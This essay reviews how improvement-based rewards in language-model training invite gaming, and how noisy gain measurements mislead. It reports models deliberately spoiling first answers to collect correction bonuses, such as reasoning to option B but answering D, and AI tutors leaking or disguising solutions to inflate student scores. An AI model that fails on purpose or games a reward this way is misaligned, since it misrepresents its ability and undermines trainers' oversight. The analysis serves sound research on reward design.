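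To prevent this, their method, SCoRe, adds a bonus for improving. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the bonus is

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

This is a raw gain, measured within a single episode against the model's first answer. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10.

### When does a wrong first answer pay?

Suppose that a trainer credits both answers with everything the episode earns, which is r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

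| First answer, second answer | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, wrong | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |

Two right answers earn the most reward when α is below 1, but a mistake followed by a correction earns more when α is above 1. A model that fails on purpose might not recover, but with α = 10, the deliberate mistake still earns more on average than two right answers if the model corrects it more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%.

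In SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues instead train each answer only on its own reward, so the first answer receives r₁ and the second receives r₂ plus the bonus. A wrong first answer therefore earns 1 less than a right one and gains nothing from the later correction. By the time the model writes the second answer, r₁ is fixed, and a right second answer always earns 11 more than a wrong one (11 against 0 after a wrong first answer, 1 against −10 after a right one). On average, the update to the second answer is the same as if its reward were 11r₂, with no r₁ term.

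The protection disappears if some of the second answer's reward flows back to the first. With a discount factor γ between the two answers, the first is credited with

$$r_1 + \gamma\,[\,r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\,]$$

In this sum, r₁ has a weight of 1 − γα, which is negative whenever γα is greater than 1. With α = 10, any γ above 0.1 would reward a model more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which keeps γα below 1, and the model went back to leaving its first answer unchanged.

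SCoRe also trains in two stages. In the first stage, only the model's second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore practises revising before it can learn to optimise only its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers, adds the bonus and relaxes the penalty. The two stages were meant to stop the model from repeating its first answer as its second, but the strong penalty also limits how much worse the first answers can get.

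In maths, the bonus didn't lower first-attempt accuracy, which was 60.0% with or without it. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it. Without the first stage, the model scored 59.2% and 61.4% on the two attempts. On a coding test, the trained model scored 52.4% on the first attempt, slightly below the original model's 53.7%, but 64.6% on the second, compared with the original's 56.7%.

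*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) tested SCoRe on two other models, again with α = 10. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for a Qwen model and from 27.0% to 32.9% for a Gemma model. Other training methods brought the Gemma model to about 37%, so SCoRe's first answers were worse than they could have been. This is weak evidence of deliberate failure, because SCoRe holds the first answers back by design for half of the training. Results also varied a lot between the three runs, and the checker couldn't parse about 5% of the Gemma model's first answers during training.

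### Broken charts

A much smaller bonus caused trouble when it did apply to the first attempt. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights to write Python code that reproduces a chart from a picture. The system runs the code and shows the model the resulting chart, or the error message if the code fails, and the model then writes a second version. Each version is scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its text, colours, layout and chart type match the original.

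In one set of runs, the reward was the second chart's score, with or without a bonus of 0.1 if the second chart scored higher than the first. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives all the words in an episode the same advantage, so the bonus applied to the first attempt too. A third run also added half of the first chart's score to the reward.

| Reward | First programs that ran | Charts that improved | Second programs that repeated the first | Final score (out of 100) |
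|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score | 91.8% | 3.4% | 46.9% | 83.9 |
| Second score and bonus | 64.5% | 87.5% | 0.3% | 84.3 |
| Second score, bonus and half the first score | 96.5% | 2.2% | 55.6% | 85.5 |

With the bonus, the model learned to write extremely poor first versions of its charts, which Tang and colleagues describe as intentional. The share of charts that improved rose 25-fold, but the final charts were only 0.4 points better. Judged by the improvement alone, the model would have seemed excellent at correcting itself.

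The bonus was so effective because the first chart's score didn't count, and the model could still write a good second version after a bad first one. Counting half of the first score stopped the collapse and gave the best final score of the three runs, but the model almost stopped revising. More than half of its second programs were copies of the first.

This repair also leaves part of the incentive in place. Suppose the model can score 0.85 on both attempts, for a total reward of 0.85 + 0.425 = 1.275. If it scores 0.80 first and then 0.85, it loses 0.025 on the first chart but gains the 0.1 bonus, for a total of 1.35. Any deliberate drop of less than 0.20 on the first chart raises the total reward. The model apparently didn't learn to do this, since only 2.2% of its charts improved, but a more capable model or a longer run might produce this behavior.

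### Right reasoning, wrong answer

A low score can't show whether a model knew better, but its written reasoning sometimes can. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, trained a Qwen model with eight billion weights on questions about images. The model wrote both answers in a single response, with a marker between them, and the whole response received one of four rewards:

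| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 |

After about 200 training steps, the model began to give wrong first answers on purpose. In a published example, the question gives the ratio of two lengths as 2:5 and the longer length as 25. The model works out that the shorter length is 10, checks the ratio and writes that the correct option is B, but gives D as its first answer. After the marker, it repeats the calculation, answers B and receives the full reward.

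The behaviour made the measurement misleading, and Ding and colleagues report that it also made training unstable and eventually weakened the model's reasoning in general.

They attribute the four rewards to *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025), but *SRPO* ranks the outcomes differently. It gives 0.5 for correcting a mistake, 0.25 for keeping a right answer, and a further 0.5 if the first answer is right. Two right answers therefore earn 0.75, more than the 0.5 for a corrected mistake. The experiment is evidence only against the altered version of the scheme.

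Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found the same problem in models with only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. When the reward was just r₂ − r₁, training often increased the reward by lowering r₁. To fix this, they subtracted only half of r₁.

In their own experiments, Abbasloo and Cheng had also seen models spoil their first answers. Their method has a model answer a question, argue against its answer, judge whether the objection is right and then answer again. The reward includes 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for judging the objection correctly. A right final answer earns 2 instead of 1 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong.

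The next table compares these rewards. The last column shows how often a model would have to recover from a deliberate mistake to get more reward, on average, than it would by giving two right answers.

| Reward | Right, right | Wrong, right | Failing pays if recovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain only | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| SCoRe, if both answers shared all the credit | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
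| Ding and colleagues | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| Wan and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.5 | Never |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | 2.4 | 2.4 at most | Never |

A model that already knows the right answer can correct a deliberate mistake almost every time, so even the 75% threshold gave little protection against failing on purpose. The reward that Cho and colleagues chose still favours failing first, yet their main model's first answers were about as accurate (45.0%) as those of a comparison model whose first answers earned no reward (46.4%). One possible reason is that small models are poor at correcting themselves, and this one fixed only about a fifth of its wrong answers. But deliberate mistakes should be easier to fix than real ones, so a stronger model could still learn to fail first under the same reward.

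### Keeping the first attempt out of the reward

Tang and colleagues address this by having the model write one first program for each chart and then eight different revisions of it. All eight revisions have the same baseline, so it cancels in group-relative training. They train the model only on the revisions, so the first attempt receives no reward and the model has no direct incentive to fail at it.

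The model also learned to revise, improving 14.4% of the charts but making 8.4% worse. However, this method doesn't train the first attempt directly, and the final score was 82.6, below the 83.9 from ordinary training. Tang and colleagues therefore added a second stage that trained both attempts on the final chart's score, with no bonus. This raised the final score to 86.0, the best in the comparison. For the full model, the extra stage took 73 hours on 160 GPUs.

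Ding and colleagues let the first answers vary but exclude them from the update in the first stage of training. They can then keep the same four rewards, because the 1.0 for a corrected mistake reinforces only the correction. But the same network produces both answers, so training one still changes the other. In the chart experiments, first answers improved even while training targeted only the revisions. This kind of side effect could also make first answers worse, so Ding and colleagues add a penalty for drifting from the original model.

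Their second stage trains the first answer only in responses where both answers are right or both are wrong, so a wrong first answer never gets credit for the correction that follows it. Leaving out the first stage lowered average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 71.7% to 69.8%, below the 70.7% reached by the best ordinary method.

A small incentive to answer wrongly at first seems to remain in the second stage, if it uses the same four rewards, as the description implies. Suppose all eight responses to a question end with the right answer, but two began with a wrong one. Those two get 1.0, the other six get 0.75, and the average is 0.81. The six responses that were right from the start are below average, so the update makes their first answers slightly less likely. Giving 1.0 to both kinds of response would avoid this.

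### Making failure expensive

A penalty for drifting from the original model reduces what the model can gain by failing at first, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Whether the model still fails depends on the size of the penalty. The usual penalty is a weight multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved.

In the example with the two lengths, the model needs to change only one letter. Suppose that the original model, after reasoning to B, would write D one time in a thousand. A model that always writes D then has a divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, at that point. With a weight of 0.01, as in SCoRe's second stage, the penalty is 0.07, much less than the 0.25 that the model gains by failing first. With a weight of 0.1, as in SCoRe's first stage for maths, the penalty is 0.69, which is more than that gain.

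A strong penalty discourages honest improvement in the first answer as much as sabotage. It can also stop training from working. When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's first-stage penalty to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the reward fell to zero. They suggest that the model's second answers were too similar to its first ones. Among wrong second answers, 93% were nearly identical to the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so a penalty that kept the first answer from changing also kept the second from changing. Training went normally after they taught the model to write two different answers.

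The alternative is to penalise early failure directly. *ReAPO* (2026) trains a model to minimise the expected number of failed attempts before its first success. Each deliberate failure adds one to that number, which removes any incentive to fail on purpose. However, this method rewards the model for succeeding quickly instead of for improving.

### A baseline that the learner can't change

The baseline can also be a fixed value instead of the learner's first attempt. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trains an agent that writes scripts for training other models. A script's reward depends on how far the resulting model's error falls below a fixed reference of 10, with extra reward for reaching a target of 3.28. If two successive scripts produce errors of 6 and 4, they earn 4 and 6. If the agent deliberately made the first script worse,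 so that its error was 9, that script would earn only 1 and the second would still earn 6. A fixed reference therefore removes the incentive to do badly at first, but it also means the agent is rewarded for success instead of improvement.

To measure a learner's own gain, a trainer can save a copy of it before training begins and use the copy's test score as the baseline. Nothing the learner does during training can change that score, so it has no incentive to do badly at first, as long as earlier training hasn't already taught it to do badly on such tests. After a long period of training, most of the measured gain will have been made long ago, and the trainer will want a new baseline to measure recent progress.

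Renewing the baseline brings back a weaker form of the problem, which economists call the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in 1980 for firms where producing more now earns the manager a bonus but raises future targets. Suppose a factory made 100 units last year, could make 120 now, and earns a bonus for every unit above the previous year's output. If it goes straight to 120, it earns the bonus for 20 units once. If it adds five units a year for four years, it earns the same total bonus with less work in the early years. This form of the problem is weaker because the manager only has to improve the factory more slowly than possible, not make it do worse than before.

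SOAR rewards a teacher for its student's improvement over a baseline. When a better student replaces the old one, the baseline is updated and the teacher's reward drops. The teacher still has no reason to save its best problems for later, because each set of problems is credited only with the gain from its own round. A teacher trained on its total reward over many rounds would take future baselines into account. Without discounting, and with a fixed number of rounds, the gains would add up to the student's final improvement, so delay alone would not increase the teacher's total reward. Delay could increase it if many small gains were rewarded more than one large gain.

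### From two attempts to a whole training run

All the AI cases of baseline lowering above come from tasks with two attempts. The model spoils its first answer and gets the reward for correcting it in the same episode, so a single update can reinforce both the spoiled answer and the correction. If a trainer instead tested a model before and after a long training run, the reward would arrive only after many updates, and ordinary algorithms wouldn't credit it to the answers on the first test.

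A model could still learn to do badly on that first test if an outer loop trained it over many such runs and reinforced whatever early behaviour came before large gains. It might also work out from its instructions that the first test sets the baseline, and fail on purpose without having been trained to. The two-attempt experiments don't test either possibility. They show that models can learn to lower the baseline within a few hundred updates when the reward applies to the first answer, but not how likely this is when the two tests are a whole training run apart.

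## How accurately can a gain be measured?

A learner that never lowers its baseline can still appear to improve when it hasn't, because every score is only an estimate of its ability. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. Over 16 attempts, its score will typically miss the true success rate by about 0.125, which is called the standard error. For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

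A gain contains the errors of both scores. Independent errors are as likely to add up as to cancel, so their variances (the squared standard errors) add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_1 - m_0) = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}$$

If a model succeeds half the time and makes 16 attempts before training and 16 after, the standard error of the measured gain is about 0.18. A model that has learned nothing will show a gain or loss of at least 3/16 in 38% of cases. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so reducing it to 0.025 requires 800 attempts before and 800 after, 50 times as many.

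### When the baseline's error does no harm

If all the candidates share a baseline, errors in it cancel when the candidates are compared. With 16 attempts per test and about 50% success, the difference between two candidates' gains has a standard error of 0.18 if they share a baseline and 0.25 if each has its own.

The baseline's error matters when a trainer compares a gain with a fixed threshold, or when a scheduler compares gains on different tasks. It also matters when the final score of one training period is reused as the baseline for the next. If that score is 0.1 too high, the first gain is 0.1 too high and the next is 0.1 too low. The errors cancel in the total, but a scheduler that uses each gain separately would treat the error as fast progress followed by forgetting.

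Random errors in a reward average out over many updates, so they mostly slow training. But versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can turn a small error into a large update. If four equally good lessons get measured gains of 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0 by chance, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the gains had been 0.40, 0.40, 0 and 0.

### The dispute over gain scores

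Psychologists have argued about gains for decades, mostly in terms of reliability. This is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the people tested, with the rest coming from error. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, give the standard textbook formula for two tests with the same spread of scores and the same reliability ρ. If people's scores on the two tests have a correlation of c, then

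$$\text{reliability of the gain} = \frac{\rho - c}{1 - c}$$

Two tests with a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 give a gain with a reliability of only 0.5. Suppose the scores on each test have a variance of 100, of which 10 is error. The variance of the gain is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40, and the two errors contribute 20 of it, or half. Subtraction removes most of the variance in real ability, because both tests measure the same ability, but keeps all the variance from error.

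In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) concluded that gain scores are rarely useful, however researchers adjust them. Bad luck on the first test raises a person's gain, so choosing people by raw gain favours those who scored low on that test. For randomized experiments, they recommended comparing final scores and using the first score only for statistical adjustment.

The adjustment subtracts only the part of the final score that the first score predicts. If both tests have a variance of 1 and their scores have a correlation of c, the raw gain has a variance of 2(1 − c) and the adjusted score has a variance of 1 − c². When c is 0.3, these variances are 1.4 and 0.91, so subtracting the whole first score gives a noisier measure than the final score alone. When c is 0.8, they fall to 0.4 and 0.36.

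Williams and Zimmerman accepted that many gain scores are unreliable, but replied that not all of them have to be, because the textbook formula assumes the worst case. If training helps some students much more than others, later scores spread out and the gain becomes more reliable. In the example above, doubling the standard deviation of the later scores raises the gain's reliability from 0.5 to 0.72. Errors that affect both tests in the same way also partly cancel.

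In *Is reliability obsolete?*, Collins (1996) questioned whether reliability is the right concept for measuring change. If every student improves by exactly ten points, their true gains don't differ, so the reliability is zero however precisely the tests measure the improvement.

Much of this dispute doesn't arise with machines. A trainer can make exact copies of a learner and give each copy a different candidate lesson. Since all the copies start from the same true baseline, their final scores are enough to compare the lessons. The trainer can also repeat a test without the learner remembering it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this is rarely possible with people because they can't completely forget their earlier thoughts.

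Reliability is still the right measure for a scheduler, which needs to tell tasks apart. Suppose the true gains on different tasks have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 16 attempts before and 16 after, at about 50% success, the reliability of the measured gains is 0.07, so 93% of their variance is noise. With 800 attempts before and 800 after, the reliability is 0.80.

### The largest gain is usually a lucky one

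Choosing the task with the largest measured gain turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks half the time and training doesn't improve it on any of them. With 16 attempts at each task before training and 16 after, the largest apparent gain in success rate will average about 0.44. If the trainer repeats both tests on that task, the gain will average zero, an effect called regression to the mean.

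About half of the false gain comes from an unlucky first score and half from a lucky later one. If the scheduler keeps the lucky score as its new baseline, the next measurement will therefore show a loss of 0.22 on average.

Selecting tasks for their low first scores has a similar effect. The ten tasks with the lowest first scores would average about 0.28 on the first test and about 0.50 on the next, an apparent gain of 0.22 without any training. A scheduler credited with this gain would be rewarded for choosing tasks whose first scores were low by chance.

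The simplest remedy is to measure the gain on the chosen task again, using new attempts from both before and after training. Another is to shrink each measured gain towards the average by multiplying its distance from the average by the reliability. If the average true gain is zero and the reliability is 0.07, a measured gain of 0.44 shrinks to about 0.03. Cronbach and Furby describe more elaborate versions that also use other information about the person.

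*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar problem with choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of a model from partway through training. One checkpoint of a search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on a set of 500. With 36 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±16 points, larger than most of the differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

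### Tests that hide or invent a gain

A test that is too hard can hide a real improvement. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 1%. With 16 attempts before training and 16 after, there is an 84% chance that both scores are zero. The usual formula would then give a standard error of zero, even though a model with a 17% success rate has a 5% chance of failing all 16 attempts.

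A test can also be too easy. In Verma's comparison, the original model scored 89.5% on school maths and the trained model scored 90.5%. With 200 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so the one-point gain is little evidence that training improved the model. Normalising the gain doesn't help, because it multiplies both the gain and its error by about ten.

Testing a model on different questions before and after training can create a false gain if the second set is easier. Suppose a model always solves half of the questions in a large pool and never solves the rest. Its scores on two random sets of 100 questions will typically differ by about 0.07, even though its answers are not random. If it gets the same 100 questions both times, the difference is zero.

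The scores being compared also have to come from the same test conditions. In one of Verma's tests, a trained model with 14 billion weights beat the original by 16.7 points when it always chose the most probable next word, but lost by 23.6 points when it was allowed to reason at length first. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the computer cluster could move a model's score by up to eight points on AIME 2024, a 30-question maths competition.

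Reusing the same questions makes scores easier to compare, but the scores become less useful as developers tune their methods to those questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly worse on the 2025 competition, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting to older tests. A harder exam could explain part of the drop, though models trained on worked examples generalised better. The risk of overfitting is greater when the gain is the reward, because every update reinforces whatever raises the score on those questions. SOAR reduces this risk by resampling its 64 test problems each round.

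### One training run is one sample

Even with a perfect test, two training runs on the same data can show different gains, because the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator, affects the order of the problems and the answers the model tries. A single run is therefore only one sample of how much a lesson usually helps, although it is enough to measure how much that particular copy of the model has learned.

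Variation between training runs is easy to confuse with evaluation noise, which is variation between repeated tests of the same model. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) tested three finished models four times each. Their scores had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on AIME 2024, but less than 0.6 points on MATH, a much larger set of problems. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to find items on a computer screen, starting three runs from identical weights and using tests with no randomness. Accuracy still differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points between the best and worst runs, depending on the test.

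Several other papers from 2026 repeated their training with three seeds. *MLToolBench* trained agents to develop machine-learning systems, *Correctness vs Efficiency* trained models to write code, and *PRIOR* trained a model to use tools when answering questions about images. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, AI agents tried to improve a smaller language model. The figures below can include some evaluation noise.

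| Work | Size of trained model (billions of weights) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 | Below 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 | 0.7–1.0 |
| *MLToolBench* | 35 | 1.0 |
| *PRIOR*, from two different starting models | 7 | 0.2 and 1.1 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 4 | Mostly 1–3, up to 6.9 |

The amount of noise can therefore change several-fold with the starting model alone, so a trainer can't safely reuse a noise estimate from another experiment. Three runs also give only a rough estimate. If results are normally distributed, about one in five sets of three runs will give a standard deviation less than half the true value.

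A one-point lead can depend on the seed. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new training method with GRPO on competition maths. On single attempts, the new method led by 8.6% to 7.6% with one seed but trailed by 8.3% to 8.4% and by 8.2% to 8.7% with the other two. When the model had 256 attempts, the new method led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

Verma calculates how many runs a fair comparison needs, using a standard deviation of five points for small training runs. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points takes about 16 runs per method, and a difference of two points takes about 99. That many runs are rarely affordable for large models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) estimated their margin of error from three runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours each. The margin was two points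 either way for the pass rate that their method would eventually reach.

### Ways to reduce the noise

The remedies differ in cost and in the kind of noise they reduce.

| Remedy | Extra computing | Noise it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions before and after | None | Unequal question difficulty |
| More attempts per question | More test answers | Chance in the answers |
| Same training seeds for every candidate | None | Training noise, but not always |
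| More training runs per candidate | A full run each | Training noise and chance in the answers |
| Log-probability instead of pass or fail | One calculation per question | Chance in the answers |

Using the same questions costs nothing and should come first. For two models A and B, the variance of the difference in their scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

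The last term is large when both models do worse on the same questions, as similar models usually do. Wang calculates how large a difference must be to be statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The threshold is about 11 points when the models answer different questions, with one answer per question. Comparing the models question by question lowers it to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

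A trainer can sometimes average over tests already run. Wang used 500 software problems to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This works only if the model changes little between checkpoints, because averaging also blurs fast learning.

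The same formula shows why training both methods on the same seeds might help. If a seed produces an easy order of problems, it may raise both scores, and that luck cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the scores of two methods had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points across three shared seeds. The difference between the scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with about 0.76 if they had varied independently.

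But in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 0.61 with common seeds, higher than the 0.47 expected if their random variation were independent. This is possibly because once two models start giving different answers, their random variation is no longer closely related, even if they see the same problems. Three seeds are too few to show how often the method works, but trying it takes no extra effort.

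Averaging over more training runs, as SOAR does with four student copies per problem set, is the most dependable way to reduce training noise, but it also takes the most compute. The table shows the standard error of the average final score, assuming that training noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a single test has a standard error of 0.05.

| Training runs | Tests per run | Standard error |
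|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.011 |

With a single run, no amount of testing can reduce the error below 0.02. It makes sense to test each run until the evaluation noise is smaller than the training noise, and only then add more runs. A less variable training method also helps. Verma found that storing each model weight in four bits cut the standard deviation across seeds to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven.

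Continuous scores can give more information per question than pass-or-fail scores. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, however long the answer, and many candidates tie, as in *CompassPlay*'s version of SOAR. A continuous score can use the probability that the model assigns to a correct answer, usually as a logarithm. If the answer is a single word and the model writes no reasoning first, this probability is exactly its success rate, so one calculation replaces hundreds of attempts. A rise from 0.1% to 1%, which 16 attempts would usually miss, raises the natural logarithm by 2.3.

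*CompassPlay* also compared estimating both of its gradients from known solutions with estimating them from right and wrong marks on sampled answers. With the marks, a run of 200 steps took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93, and the model was less accurate after the same amount of computing. Each version ran only once.

The log-probability of a reference solution doesn't quite measure a model's ability to solve problems. A model that reasons before answering can reach the right answer in many ways, and the reference solution shows only one of them. The solution's probability can rise because the model has picked up its wording, or fall because the model has found a better method. A trainer who uses log-probability as a reward because it takes little compute therefore still needs to check occasionally that the model solves more problems.

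## What must a test contain for a gain to count as learning?

Even a precisely measured gain may not come from learning if a student can pass the later test without having learned anything. The clearest examples come from AI tutors, which are language models that talk a student through a problem and receive a reward for how well the student does afterwards. In most of this research the student is also a language model with fixed weights, so it can only learn from the conversation in its prompt.

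Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen tutor this way, using a method now called TutorRL. The tutor and a Llama student discuss a maths problem for up to 16 turns. The student then attempts the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in its prompt. The tutor's reward is the student's success rate, which the tutor can raise most easily by stating the answer.

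A tutor trained on this reward alone gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, compared with 29.3% before training. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points after the conversation, compared with 11.3 points with the untrained tutor. Some tutors disguised the giveaway as a question, such as "2+3=?".

To discourage this, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues subtract a penalty λ when other models judge that the tutor gave away the answer or was unhelpful. Suppose a student always succeeds after being told the answer, but only 60% of the time after being taught without it. The tutor's average reward is 1 − λ for telling and 0.6 for teaching, so teaching gets the higher reward only if λ is above 0.4. On a harder problem, where teaching works only 20% of the time, λ has to be above 0.8. A single penalty therefore can't suit every problem, and a large one discourages useful hints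 that a judge might reject. With λ = 1.5, the tutor gave away only 5.4% of solutions, but the student's improvement fell to 21.2 points.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma* changes the test instead of adjusting the penalty. Its method, EDUARDO, works as follows:

1. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a variant of each problem with different numbers or a different story. For example, a question about the prime factors of 85,085 becomes one about 34,034.
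2. The student attempts the variant 16 times, and its success rate becomes the baseline. The tutor can't lower this baseline, because no conversation has taken place yet.
3. The tutor and student discuss the original problem. The tutor never sees the variant.
4. The algorithm replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)" but keeps the student's words.
5. The student attempts the variant another 16 times with this edited conversation in its prompt.
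6. The tutor earns the normalised gain if the student improved, or the raw loss if it got worse. Overlong messages or reasoning reduce a positive reward.
7. A judge model checks that the tutor made no factual errors and didn't give away the solution. If the tutor fails either condition, its reward is −0.2, whatever the gain.

In the prime-factor example, the student solved the variant in three of its first 16 attempts. If it solves nine of the next 16, the normalised gain is 0.46. The formula scales up gains but not losses, so chance alone produces a slightly positive average gain. If a student's success rate is 50% before and after the conversation, a tutor that teaches nothing earns about 0.05 on average.

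The next table shows which kinds of tutoring can raise the reward under each test.

| What the tutor does | Same problem, words visible | Variant, words visible | Variant, tutor's words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the final answer | Yes | No | No |
| Explains the method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has the student repeat the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helps the student work out the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

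Even the strictest of these tests can't distinguish the last two tutors. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer into words the algorithm doesn't hide. Other tutors sent messages with no content while the student improved through its own attempts. The judge therefore also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should say or never engages with the problem.

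### Why the tutor still gave away solutions

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers trained a tutor with four billion weights using the full method and three versions of it, each with one part removed. The last two columns show how often a scoring model scored the AI tutor's next message higher than the human teacher's. The conversations, all led by human teachers, come from MathDial, where language models simulated the students, and Eedi, which has real students.

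| Version | Student's gain | Solutions given away | Preferred, MathDial | Preferred, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% | 72% |
| No conditions on the tutor's conduct | 0.23 | 61% | 65% | 74% |
| Tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% | 59% |
| Test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% | 65% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and its student gained about as much as with the full method. Because the tutor's words were hidden, giving away the solution no longer increased the reward, but it wasn't penalized either. Training doesn't favor teaching over giving away the solution when both produce the same gain, so a better test alone didn't stop the tutor from doing it.

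The evidence for the other parts is weaker. The version with visible words gave away the fewest solutions, but 27% of its messages reached the student empty because the tutor had used up its word limit on reasoning, and an empty message can't give anything away. Removing the conditions also slightly raised the preference rate on Eedi. Each version had only one training run, with one seed and one model size, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

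The share of solutions given away also depends heavily on the judge. The untrained Qwen model gave away 29.3% of solutions in the TutorRL evaluation but 93% in this one, where the TutorRL tutor gave away 83%.

### How EDUARDO did on other tests

The largest EDUARDO tutor, with 27 billion weights, increased its student's gain from 0.22 to 0.29. But gain doesn't distinguish well between tutors. Two tutors that revealed most solutions still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14. The untrained four-billion-weight tutor sent empty messages 70% of the time, and its student still gained 0.10. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the student's extra attempts. A useful control would be a tutor that sends only "go on" for the same number of turns.

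For this reason, the researchers base their claims about teaching quality on outside benchmarks. Training raised the large tutor's preference rate from 82% to 89% on MathDial but lowered it from 84% to 82% on Eedi. On TutorMoments, which continues real tutoring conversations with a different simulated student, the trained tutor scored 0.96 for supporting the student's thinking, compared with 0.60 for its untrained version and 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8. When the prompt included the scoring criteria, the tutor and Opus both scored 0.98 on support, but Opus scored higher on rigour (0.92 to 0.67).

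These results show that the tutor's behaviour carries over to other students and judges. But the benchmarks score what a tutor says, so they can't show whether a person would learn more from it.

### What a short test leaves out

Training changed the tutor in ways the reward didn't explicitly target. On TutorMoments, requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Both get the student to write down reasoning that it can reuse in the test. But the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently.

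Good tutors gradually withdraw their support so that the student learns to manage without it. The benefit comes on later problems, but an EDUARDO episode ends after one problem. Suppose guided practice raises the next test score by 0.3, while independent work raises it by only 0.2 but also adds 0.1 to the gain from each of the next two lessons. Independent work then produces a total gain of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for guided practice, but a tutor rewarded only for the next test will learn to avoid it.

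A trainer who wants lasting learning therefore has to test three things:

- **Transfer:** can the student solve a new problem of the same kind without help?
- **Retention:** can it still do so after a delay and other work?
- **Later learning:** does it learn the next topic faster than an identical student that missed the lesson?

EDUARDO tests only transfer, and only to close variants. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of transfer.

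Delaying the test would not measure retention in EDUARDO's student. If the conversation stays in its prompt, its success rate a week later will be the same apart from chance, and if the conversation is removed, the whole gain disappears. A retention test needs a student that updates its weights or keeps its own notes, and then does other work before the test. Models that learn through their weights can forget much of what they learn. The model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment forgot almost as many problems as it learned.

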